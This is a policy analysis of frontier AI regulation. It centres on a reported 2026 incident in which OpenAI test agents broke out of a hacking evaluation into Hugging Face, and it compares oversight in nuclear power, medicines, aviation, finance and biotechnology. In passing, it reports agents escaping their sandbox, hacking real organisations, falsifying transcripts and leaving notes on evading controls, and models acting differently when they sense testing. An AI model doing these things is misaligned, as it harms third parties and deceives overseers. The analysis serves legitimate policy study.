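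In 2023 the Senate Commerce Committee published a letter objecting to an article by Khan. According to the letter, AI code had "no inherent ability" to violate Section 5 "apart from its use by a consumer". That limit is odd in light of the Hugging Face incident, where the code did damage before any consumer used it. But a company might make the same argument to resist an FTC case about an internal test.

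The FTC's current leadership doesn't see the agency as an AI supervisor either. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told senators in April 2026 that the FTC was a "law enforcer" and "not a general economic regulator", according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026). He called Section 5 a workhorse for data security cases but said it was not ideally suited to the modern data economy. The FTC also has less leverage over companies than it used to. Mondaq's *FTC Oversight Hearing* notes that a Supreme Court decision ended the agency's power to win equitable monetary relief, which it had used to recover consumers' losses, and that recoveries have since fallen significantly.

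A negligence suit would not require proof of criminal intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss for which the law allows compensation. According to Alston & Bird, a recent California law generally prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability solely because the system acted autonomously.

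Two obstacles remain. Courts often refuse compensation for financial losses without injury or physical damage, and the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion may fall under that rule. Reasonable care is also hard to define for tests that only a few companies perform. A judge could look at what those companies normally do, but Anthropic soon disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during testing, so normal practice may have been careless too.

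Above all, private lawsuits set standards for an industry only when victims bring them, and a settlement usually keeps the evidence confidential. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation in the investigation. That may have been a sensible choice for Hugging Face, but it does not set a standard for the industry. Some reformers would hold developers liable without proof of carelessness when no user or intermediary is at fault. That would remove the argument over reasonable care, but someone would still have to bring a claim.

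### The duties to report

A reporting law can be useful even when nobody sues. But Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, that California's SB 53 arguably did not require a report of the incident, though the law seems at first to fit it well. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. New York and Illinois define reportable incidents the same way.

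That leaves deception by a model against its own developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. LawAI has since reported that some agents falsified their transcripts, which makes deception much easier to argue. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. The law also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is the hardest condition to meet because the damage was small and nobody was hurt.

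SB 53 also covers only incidents involving a frontier model, and it is not publicly known whether the unreleased model chiefly responsible for the break-in had passed the law's compute threshold. Even if the law applied, OpenAI would have had to report only the date, the reason the incident qualified, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. California's government has since asked its agencies to recommend a broader definition that would cover incidents like this one.

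European law came closer. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and OpenAI did report this one. But LawAI shows that the duty is uncertain, because legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems, such as medical devices, and later applied it to the general-purpose models those systems are built on. The definition covers death, serious damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, certain violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property seems to fit this incident, and lawyers appear to take "property" here to mean physical objects.

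The Commission has tried to fix the definition with guidelines that treat a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident. The guidelines' examples include a model copying itself out of a secure environment, so a breach can arguably be something a model does as well as something done to it. The code of practice that OpenAI signed contains a similar commitment and sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court.

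The act may also not apply to a model its developer has never put on the European market. It exempts research, testing and development before that point, but not testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear which of these covers a model that escapes from a laboratory test into a real company's computers. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to update the act for this reason. OpenAI never intended to release the model most responsible for the incident. Another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July while the incident was under way, and LawAI thinks its involvement more naturally triggered the duty to report. If OpenAI had tested only its internal model that week, it would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident. OpenAI did not report the May incident on the Ruby registry to the AI Office.

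Timing also limited the Commission, which could investigate companies and impose fines under these rules only from 2 August, more than three weeks after the break-in (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It seems to have used its new powers promptly. By the end of August, the AI Office had reportedly sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind formal requests for documents on their internal security (Mondaq, *AI Round-Up*, 2026).

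HSF Kramer point out that British and European data-protection rules on personal data breaches apply whether or not a human attacker is involved. However, the duty to report a breach falls mainly on the organisation that holds the data. In this case that is Hugging Face, so a regulator would learn what Hugging Face had lost but not why the test had gone wrong.

### Many investigators, no supervisor

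State and federal authorities responded to the Hugging Face hack. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama then issued a subpoena under its consumer protection law (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack*). In September, a Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management began an inquiry (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes a California subpoena in October and reports of a wider FTC investigation. Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring a year earlier, served its own subpoena by early November (Baker, 2026, *Delaware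 DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

This is good evidence for relying on existing regulators. A subpoena can obtain far more than the short description that SB 53 requires, and none of these authorities needed a new statute to issue one. If several authorities find the same failure, OpenAI will face pressure to correct it.

But the authorities all got involved after the hacking, and each was looking for violations of its own laws. The states also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could run them safely. If OpenAI had refused, the states would have needed a court order, and a judge would have had to decide what a safe test looks like. Instead, OpenAI decided that itself. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) describes a gap in how the US responds to serious incidents in training and testing that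 pose no imminent risk of catastrophe. A new authority with a continuing duty to supervise the laboratories could fill that gap, and so could an existing agency if legislators gave it that duty and the staff to carry it out.

### What the White House did with its existing powers

The federal executive faced the same lack of law and tried several ways to work around it. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced its voluntary testing agreements with leading developers. A broader executive order was ready for signature on 21 May, but President Trump called off the ceremony because he disliked the text. PBS quotes him as saying of America's lead in AI, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way".

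The president signed a revised version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, tells officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It also tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, though an executive order can't change what counts as a crime.

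A president can direct federal agencies but needs a basis in statute to impose new duties on private companies, so a voluntary scheme was partly a legal necessity. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) still identifies significant new institutions in the scheme, including the classified benchmarks and a period of government review. The order has one clear advantage over the state laws, which is that it selects models by what they can do instead of by the computing power used to train them. But it concentrates on hacking and on the weeks before release. The Hugging Face break-in happened before the 1 August deadline for designing the framework, and even a finished framework would not have covered an internal test of a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

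Also in June, the government placed temporary export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export-control law is one of the few existing powers that can bind a developer quickly. The Commerce Department can require a licence before an American company supplies sensitive technology to foreigners, sometimes including those in the United States. Congress exempted these decisions from most of the usual requirements for public notice and court review. For a company with foreign customers and staff, such a control can come close to a restriction on release. The administration requested changes from OpenAI instead of ordering them.

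Critics called this treatment inconsistent. One complaint is that the government disclaimed licensing on 2 June and imposed something close to it the same month. The two actions do not legally conflict, because the disclaimer limits only what that section of the order authorises and does not affect the export-control statutes. But a developer that had read the order as a promise of voluntary cooperation could reasonably feel misled.

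The other version is that officials treated the two companies differently. That could be justified if one company's model was more dangerous than the other's. Epoch AI's index had put Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview further ahead of the trend in hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but that result doesn't establish how dangerous the later models were, and the government's benchmark is classified. Unless the government publishes its standard and its reasons, outsiders can't tell whether officials applied the same test to both companies.

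Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon made suspicion more likely. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Defense Department declared it a supply chain risk under a 2018 procurement law. A federal appeals court later upheld the decision, although it accepted that Anthropic had acted without bad motives. The law covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority read "manipulate" to include openly declared limits on the product's use. LawAI has argued in detail that Congress was thinking of spies, hidden back doors and counterfeit parts when it wrote the law. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. In a separate case, a district judge concluded that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism. These events explain why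 some people would want to see the reasons for the June export controls, though they don't prove that the controls were a punishment.

The executive could therefore act without a frontier AI statute. It could do so within weeks, which few legislatures manage, and flexible powers have some value when models change every few months. But it could only ask for cooperation or use laws designed for foreign adversaries and saboteurs. A statute could specify which capabilities justify restricting a model, require officials to give reasons, and let a company appeal. Congress could give those powers to the Commerce Department as easily as to a new agency. By August, however, there were reports that the White House itself might consider an independent regulator for AI models, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026).

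## How are other dangerous technologies overseen?

Congress has usually responded to dangerous technologies by creating or strengthening a specialised agency. Nuclear power, medicines and aviation each have their own agency, and finance has several. Biotechnology is the exception, because in 1986 the Reagan administration decided that existing agencies could regulate it under existing laws. People on both sides of the frontier AI debate cite these fields as models, but each arrangement depends on conditions that AI may not meet.

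### Nuclear power

Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Engineers analyse how the plant would behave in an accident and estimate how often its core would suffer serious damage. The commission's usual benchmark is no more than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Congress created the commission in 1974 to take over from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

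Once a nuclear plant is running, at least two government inspectors work there full time. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on NRC Resident Inspectors Program*, these resident inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and listen to employees' safety concerns. The commission has about 150 of them, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. To protect their independence, it discourages them from socialising with plant employees and moves them to another plant after seven years at most.

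The resident inspector programme began before the country's worst nuclear accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* traces it to a pilot in 1974. The commission had 20 resident inspectors in 1978, but the accident sped up the expansion, and by 1981 every operating plant had inspectors.

In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted for changes that, together with other recent and proposed ones, cut its routine inspection hours by 38%. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies this by the plants' improved performance since 2000, although an executive order and an act of Congress had also pushed for it. The commission is keeping its resident inspectors. It will also still assess each plant in the same seven areas of safety, as Morgan Lewis' *Continuing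 Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains.

The nuclear industry pays for most of its own regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts the agency's budget at $971.5 million, of which it must recover $818.8 million, or 84%, in fees.

A separate law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, covers compensation for the public. It encouraged companies to build reactors by capping what they would owe after an accident, and it makes them arrange the money in advance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current sums. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The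 Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this second layer as the industry insuring itself. With 95 reactors taking part, the two layers come to:

$500 million + (95 × $158 million) ≈ $15.5 billion

A 5% surcharge on the second layer can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. If that runs out, Congress has to decide whether to provide more.

The scheme's one serious test was the Three Mile Island accident. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. A worse accident could easily exceed the cap. Environment America's *Feds extend nuclear power subsidy* compares the cap with the cost of the Fukushima disaster in Japan, reportedly more than $90 billion, of which the American scheme would cover less than a fifth. Supporters of the act reply that victims would get even less from a bankrupt operator.

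Sharing the cost also gives every owner a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. After Three Mile Island, the owners set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which reviews its members' plants and keeps the results confidential. Its reviews supplement government inspections.

### Medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine, and its control starts before the drug is tested on people. After laboratory and animal tests, the company must send the agency its results and wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the first human trial. The company then tests the drug on a few dozen volunteers, mainly to establish a safe dose, and next on up to several hundred patients. The final trials involve hundreds or thousands of patients and often compare the drug with a placebo or an existing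 treatment. If the FDA approves the drug, the manufacturer must still report serious side effects, and the agency can withdraw its approval.

Congress began requiring evidence that new drugs were safe in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. In 1962 it also required evidence that they worked, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States.

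Drug companies pay much of the cost of their oversight by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2025 a drug application with clinical data cost more than $4.3 million to file, according to BioSpace's *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary Proposes Lowering Industry User Fees*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) shows that fees supply $3.641 billion of the agency's $7.069 billion budget and 73% of its money for human drugs. The industry group BIO (2026) says that the drug fees, which Congress introduced in 1992, have largely ended the "drug lag", when Americans waited longer than others for new medicines. Congress has to renew these fees every five years, and the FDA's current authority to collect them ends in September 2027.

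The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that wants stronger regulation of technology companies, has examined which features of FDA regulation would carry over to AI. It thinks the FDA's strength comes from its power to keep a drug off the market until the agency approves it. The FDA can also ban people from the industry for falsifying trial records. AI has no equivalent approval step, and it isn't obvious where to put one. For example, a law that covered everyone who builds AI for internal use would treat Walmart as an AI company.

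AI Now also worries that the fees give companies leverage, because the FDA negotiates with them over how it will spend the money. Its estimate that fees paid for 65% of the FDA's work in 2022 is too high for the whole agency. Based on Congressional Research Service figures, the share that year was 46% overall and 66% for human drugs.

A new agency would also start with less legal authority than the FDA had for decades. Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*. AI Now therefore advises Congress to state an AI agency's powers explicitly, including the power to interpret unclear terms. Doing so is harder for AI than for drugs because nobody knows which terms will matter in five years.

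Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, reached similar conclusions with Carson Ezell in the 2024 paper "An FDA for AI?". They found several weak points in the comparison. The product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, and many companies besides the developer help turn a model into a service. They thought that better testing, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, might eventually make approval workable. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and calls for serious consideration of an approval system, but it also lists preparations that should come before applying one to frontier models.

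Most of this debate concerns approval for sale, but the 30-day wait before human trials may be the more useful precedent for AI because it controls a dangerous experiment. A similar rule would have required OpenAI to describe its July hacking test, which it ran with filters off, to a regulator beforehand. The regulator would have needed staff who could spot a weak sandbox.

### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of each type of airliner, the factory that builds it and each finished aircraft. It also licenses pilots and airlines. Manufacturers must show that any failure that could destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Taxes on tickets and fuel fund most of the FAA's work.

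A different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. Congress made it fully independent in 1974. It can't make rules or fine anyone, but it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises an airline, because it has no certification decisions to defend. Lawyers suing for damages can't use the board's conclusions as evidence, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. Pilots can also report near misses to NASA in confidence, usually with some protection from penalties.

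The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 oversaw them. The Boeing employees knew the aircraft better than any official could, but Boeing paid their salaries and controlled their careers.

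The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing made it more powerful during development and later admitted that two of the company's pilots had deceived the FAA about the change. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that a crew would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. Congressional investigators found that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

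Congress responded in 2020 with a law that kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The agency now approves the people who act on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work. Ending delegation would have required the FAA to hire hundreds of specialists it had never been able to recruit. An AI regulator would face the same shortage, so it would probably have to rely on developers' tests too. Judging by the MAX, it should at least choose which tests to repeat and have a right to be told about late design changes.

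### Finance

Supervisors examine large American banks continuously. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people working on each of the eight largest banking groups. Banks send them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the supervisors can demand almost any document, question staff and attend meetings. They mostly judge whether the bank manages its own risks well, and look at the underlying data when an answer worries them. Some supervisors have desks inside the banks, as nuclear inspectors do at plants, but they can do much of the work elsewhere.

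Peter Wills argued in a 2025 paper that governments should supervise frontier developers in this way, with powers to delay, change or reverse a release. The approach suits companies that are hard for outsiders to understand, change quickly and have strong reasons to game a fixed test. It is expensive, so it makes sense only where failures are very harmful and there are few companies to watch. Frontier AI meets all these conditions. Supervision would also cover internal testing, which a check before release would miss. Supervisors could read a developer's records of its agents' behaviour, examine models on the company's premises without any copy of the weights leaving, and ask why a manager had approved a risky test.

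Continuous access to a bank doesn't guarantee that supervisors will act on the problems they find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed supervisors for not pressing the bank hard enough after they found its problems. Before 2008, supervisors concentrated on individual banks and missed how one bank's failure could bring down others. They have since tested many banks against the same hypothetical crisis. Political support for strict oversight also tends to fade in good times. A July speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025) links the weakening of bank rules to repeated cycles of boom and bust.

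The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees stockbrokers. It is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that the industry funds and that makes and enforces rules for its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* reports that FINRA's rules covered nearly 4,000 firms and about 640,000 brokers in 2016, and that FINRA imposed $95.1 million in fines in 2015. In September 2026 Lawfare described a Treasury-backed proposal for a similar body for frontier AI, which would also report to the SEC.

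FINRA's history shows that self-regulation needed increasing government backing. The Cato Institute recounts that Congress let exchanges largely govern themselves in 1934 and extended this approach to other brokers a few years later. An early SEC chairman compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. By 1975, failures had led Congress to give the SEC much more power over private regulators' rules and penalties. FINRA has also missed serious fraud. Its own 2009 review found that it had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud worth about $7 billion, years before the government stopped him.

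Courts have also been limiting FINRA. In a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Cato expects private AI regulators to face the same difficulty. A private body that could keep a model off the market would be using government power, so the Constitution would require officials to supervise it closely, which would bring back some of the delay that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

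The credit rating agencies did much worse. Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into bonds and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another. Investors had little choice but to use the ratings, because SEC rules had relied on certain agencies since 1975 and regulators let institutions treat highly rated bonds as safe. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. McIntosh (2026) concludes in *Credit Ratings and the Unequal Costs of the 2008 Crisis* that ratings paid for by issuers helped fuel the crisis, but issuers still pay for most ratings.

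In a September 2026 article for the Roosevelt Institute, Graham Steele, a former senior Treasury official, draws on this history to argue that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role in AI but can't replace public oversight. He also warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies. The histories of FINRA and the rating agencies both support his argument for public oversight. FINRA became more dependable as the SEC gained power over it. The rating agencies had official status but very little government oversight, and their customers were the companies they judged. An AI auditor whom a developer can choose, pay and replace would have the same incentives as the rating agencies.

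### Biotechnology

When genetic engineering reached the market in the 1980s, Congress didn't create a biotechnology agency. Instead, the White House's 1986 Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology divided the work among three existing agencies. The FDA deals with food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture with plants that might become pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with pesticides and certain microbes. The framework rested on the idea that a product's risks depend on what it is and how people use it, not on whether genetic engineering produced it. People who want existing regulators to oversee AI make much the same argument.

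The United States regulates genetically engineered crops under existing laws, so companies could bring them to market without waiting for Congress to pass a new one. This approach has worked fairly well for ordinary products. Engineered varieties now cover more than 90% of American maize, soybean and cotton fields. A 2016 review by the National Academies of Sciences found no sign that engineered crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones.

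Regulators had trouble with products that didn't fit the old categories. The Department of Agriculture's authority over engineered plants depended on a connection to plant pests, which many had because developers often used a pest bacterium to insert new genes. In 2011 the department concluded that it had no authority over a lawn grass engineered by a different method, though the method didn't make the grass any safer. The FDA had to treat a fast-growing salmon's added genes as a veterinary drug and took about two decades to approve the fish. Responsibility for some engineered mosquitoes moved from the FDA to the EPA in 2017. The Department of Agriculture tried to modernise its rules in 2020, but a court threw out the new rules in 2024.

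Coordination has failed too. In 1998 the EPA approved a type of maize called StarLink for animal feed only, because it might cause allergies in people. The approval depended on farmers and grain companies keeping StarLink apart from other maize that looked identical. Two years later it turned up in taco shells, and manufacturers had to recall hundreds of products, though investigators never confirmed an allergic reaction.

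In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) say governments build up "regulatory debt" when they stretch laws written for other purposes to cover new technology. The term is adapted from "technical debt", which programmers use when quick fixes make software harder to change later. Ramzanali and Lenhart write about AI and the big technology companies, and they want Congress to create an expert agency. The lawn grass and the salmon are good examples of regulatory debt, though its drawbacks have been tolerable for crops that turned out to be safe.

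The framework is also weakest on laboratory research, where frontier AI has caused the most alarm. It covers products, but much of the risk in biology comes from research. Federal safety guidelines for genetic experiments bind only institutions that take certain government funding, so a privately funded laboratory can often ignore them. Congress filled part of this gap in 2002 with a separate law on dangerous pathogens, which applies to anyone who holds them.

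### The five fields compared

| | Nuclear power | Medicines | Aviation | Finance | Biotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What** | Reactors and nuclear materials | Drugs and vaccines | Aircraft, pilots and airlines | Banks, brokers and rating agencies | Engineered crops, animals and microbes |
| **When** | Before building and throughout operation | Before human trials, before sale and afterwards | Before use and afterwards | Continuously | Mostly before sale |
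| **By whom** | NRC | FDA | FAA; a separate board investigates crashes | Several bank regulators; SEC and FINRA | FDA, EPA and Department of Agriculture |
| **On what evidence** | Accident analysis and daily inspection | Staged trials | Engineering analysis and flight tests | Company records, examinations and stress tests | Company data on each product |
| **Who pays** | Mostly licensees | Mostly drug companies | Mostly ticket and fuel taxes | Mostly the industry | Mostly taxpayers, with some fees |
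| **Main laws** | Atomic Energy Act; Price-Anderson Act; 1974 act creating the NRC; 2019 fee law | 1938 drug act; 1944 act covering vaccines; user-fee laws; 1986 vaccine compensation law | 1958 aviation act; 1974 act on the safety board; 2020 certification law | Banking acts; 1934 securities act; 2006 rating agency law; 2010 reform act | Food and drug, plant protection, pesticide and toxic substances acts |

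None of the five fields rests on one law. All five rest on several, including biotechnology, which has no agency of its own.

The number of laws is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends partly on drafting. Price-Anderson, the nuclear liability law, is formally section 170 of the Atomic Energy Act, so licensing and liability could be counted as one statute. Congress also tends to add a law after each disaster, so a field with several laws may simply have had several disasters. The different jobs these laws do are stronger evidence. In nuclear power, one set of rules is meant to prevent accidents and another to compensate the victims. In aviation, a separate law keeps crash investigators independent of the agency whose decisions they may have to criticise. A single AI statute could be enough, but it would need to include all of these parts.

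### Does frontier AI resemble these fields?

Frontier AI has no safety measure comparable to those used in other fields. Nuclear engineers can debate whether a reactor meets the once-in-10,000-years benchmark, and aircraft designers can do the same with one failure in a billion hours. Bank supervisors have capital ratios, and drug reviewers can count how many patients got better. A model's 73% success rate on hacking tasks describes what it can do, but nobody can convert that into a yearly probability of disaster. INSEAD Knowledge draws a similar contrast with finance, where regulators know which kinds of risk they are looking for, while AI is full of "unknown unknowns".

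Yet the older regulators didn't start with good measures either. The US government was licensing reactors in the 1950s, two decades before the first major study of accident probabilities, and the NRC adopted numerical safety goals only in 1986. Regulators helped produce the standards that now make their work look scientific. The lack of a standard for AI is therefore a poor reason to do without a regulator, though a new one shouldn't be given a fixed pass mark to enforce from its first day.

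AI models are harder to test than drugs. Drug trials predict fairly well because a pill works the same way in a trial as it does in ordinary use, but a model may not. During safety tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it thought someone was testing it, and a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Users also give models tools and computing budgets that the testers never tried. The closest parallel is the 737 MAX, whose safety analysis relied on a wrong assumption about how pilots would behave. Evidence from real use matters more when tests are unreliable, which favours continuous supervision and prompt incident reports over a single examination before release.

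AI models also change faster than drugs or reactors. An approved drug is the same molecule ten years later, and a reactor can run for 60 years or more, but AI developers replace their best models within months and change the safeguards and tools around them in between. If AI models went through trials as long as those for medicines, most would be obsolete before the trials ended. Supervising the company, which lawyers call entity-based regulation, avoids this problem because a company's security, its testing methods and the people who approve risky experiments change more slowly than its models.

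Frontier AI also lacks a long accident record. The NRC could cut its inspections because it had 25 years of results under its current system, but an AI regulator would have no comparable record to use in deciding which checks to drop. A short record also makes independent investigation more valuable, since investigators have to learn more from each accident. Nobody in the United States has the job of investigating an AI incident and publishing the cause without also deciding whom to punish. The state attorneys general looking into the Hugging Face break-in are collecting evidence for possible lawsuits, which gives OpenAI's lawyers a strong reason to say as little as possible.

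Insurance is usually hard to arrange without an accident record, because insurers can't work out what to charge. Price-Anderson's second layer partly avoids this problem by collecting money from reactor owners after an accident, so nobody has to estimate the odds beforehand. A similar pool for AI would be much smaller. Five frontier developers paying $158 million each would raise $790 million. To match the roughly $15 billion in the reactor owners' shared layer, each would have to promise $3 billion, and that money could go toward accidents caused by its closest rivals.

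## What kinds of dedicated body have been proposed?

Designs for an American frontier AI regulator are mostly modeled on older agencies. The campaign group ControlAI wants a commission like the SEC, funded by fees like the FDA's. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded body like FINRA. The most detailed bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create a post in the Commerce Department to license private inspectors. The European Union already has a supervisor, the AI Office. All these bodies would look for much the same dangers, such as hacking skills and loss of control. They differ more over who could stop a model and who that person would answer to.

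The American designs start from the voluntary system in the June executive order, under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days. The period was 90 days in an earlier outline, according to Defense One (2026). The final order states only that it doesn't authorise agencies to require licences or advance approval, though Defense One incorrectly describes it as forbidding them to do so. Any binding version of these designs would need an act of Congress.

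### An independent agency

In September 2023 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, published a one-page framework for an independent oversight body. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee that had heard Altman call for licensing four months earlier. The framework would require a licence for developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and for companies using AI in risky ways, such as facial recognition. To keep the licence, they would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict rules on conflicts of interest. The framework did not cover emergency powers, the budget or how to choose the body's leaders.

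By September 2026 the two senators were asking for something narrower, a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, the bill that would set it up. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. The bill would give the work to the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories already do classified research on nuclear weapons.

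The department would have 90 days to start testing models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and some tests would be classified, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The tests would cover loss of control, "scheming behavior", use as a weapon by foreign adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure. They would also cover serious damage to civil liberties and competition, which most frontier AI proposals leave to other laws.

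S. 2938 would bar developers from deploying a model unless they join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over the material the department asks for, which can include the model's weights. Deploying the model anyway would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill requires no licence and sets no pass mark, so a model that did badly in the tests could still go on sale. Within a year, the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might revive the idea of a licensing agency. Taxpayers would fund the programme, so it would not depend on the industry for money, but the Secretary of Energy answers to the president.

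ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is closer to the 2023 framework and much stricter. ControlAI campaigns against the development of superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence in all areas. The proposal would move the government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, out of the Commerce Department and make it a permanent independent agency. The president would nominate several commissioners for staggered terms, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. ControlAI doesn't specify whether the president could dismiss a commissioner early, which affects the agency's independence at least as much as the balance of parties.

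The agency would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train any model using more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. Data centres capable of more than 10^17 operations per second would need another, and would have to check who their customers were. Businesses building products on a licensed model would need a third, for which they would declare the product's purpose and sector.

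The threshold for data centres is surprisingly low. Running at full speed, a centre exactly at the threshold would take about three years to train a model that needed a training licence:

10^25 operations ÷ 10^17 operations per second = 10^8 seconds ≈ 3.2 years

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so roughly a hundred of them together would need a licence. The largest developers use hundreds of thousands of chips. A low threshold makes it harder to hide a large training run by splitting it among small sites, but it would also cover many universities and ordinary businesses.

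ControlAI would ban AI systems that can escape their designated environment, surpass human intelligence in general tasks, or improve or develop other AI systems, even those below the computing thresholds. A board of experts could order the shutdown of a dangerous model or application. The agency could fund itself with fees from the companies it regulates. ControlAI is flexible about the agency's location and accepts that Congress might keep it in the Commerce Department, but advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies.

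### An office in the Commerce Department

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the FRONTIER Act with two other members of each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on 23 July. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to introduce it again.

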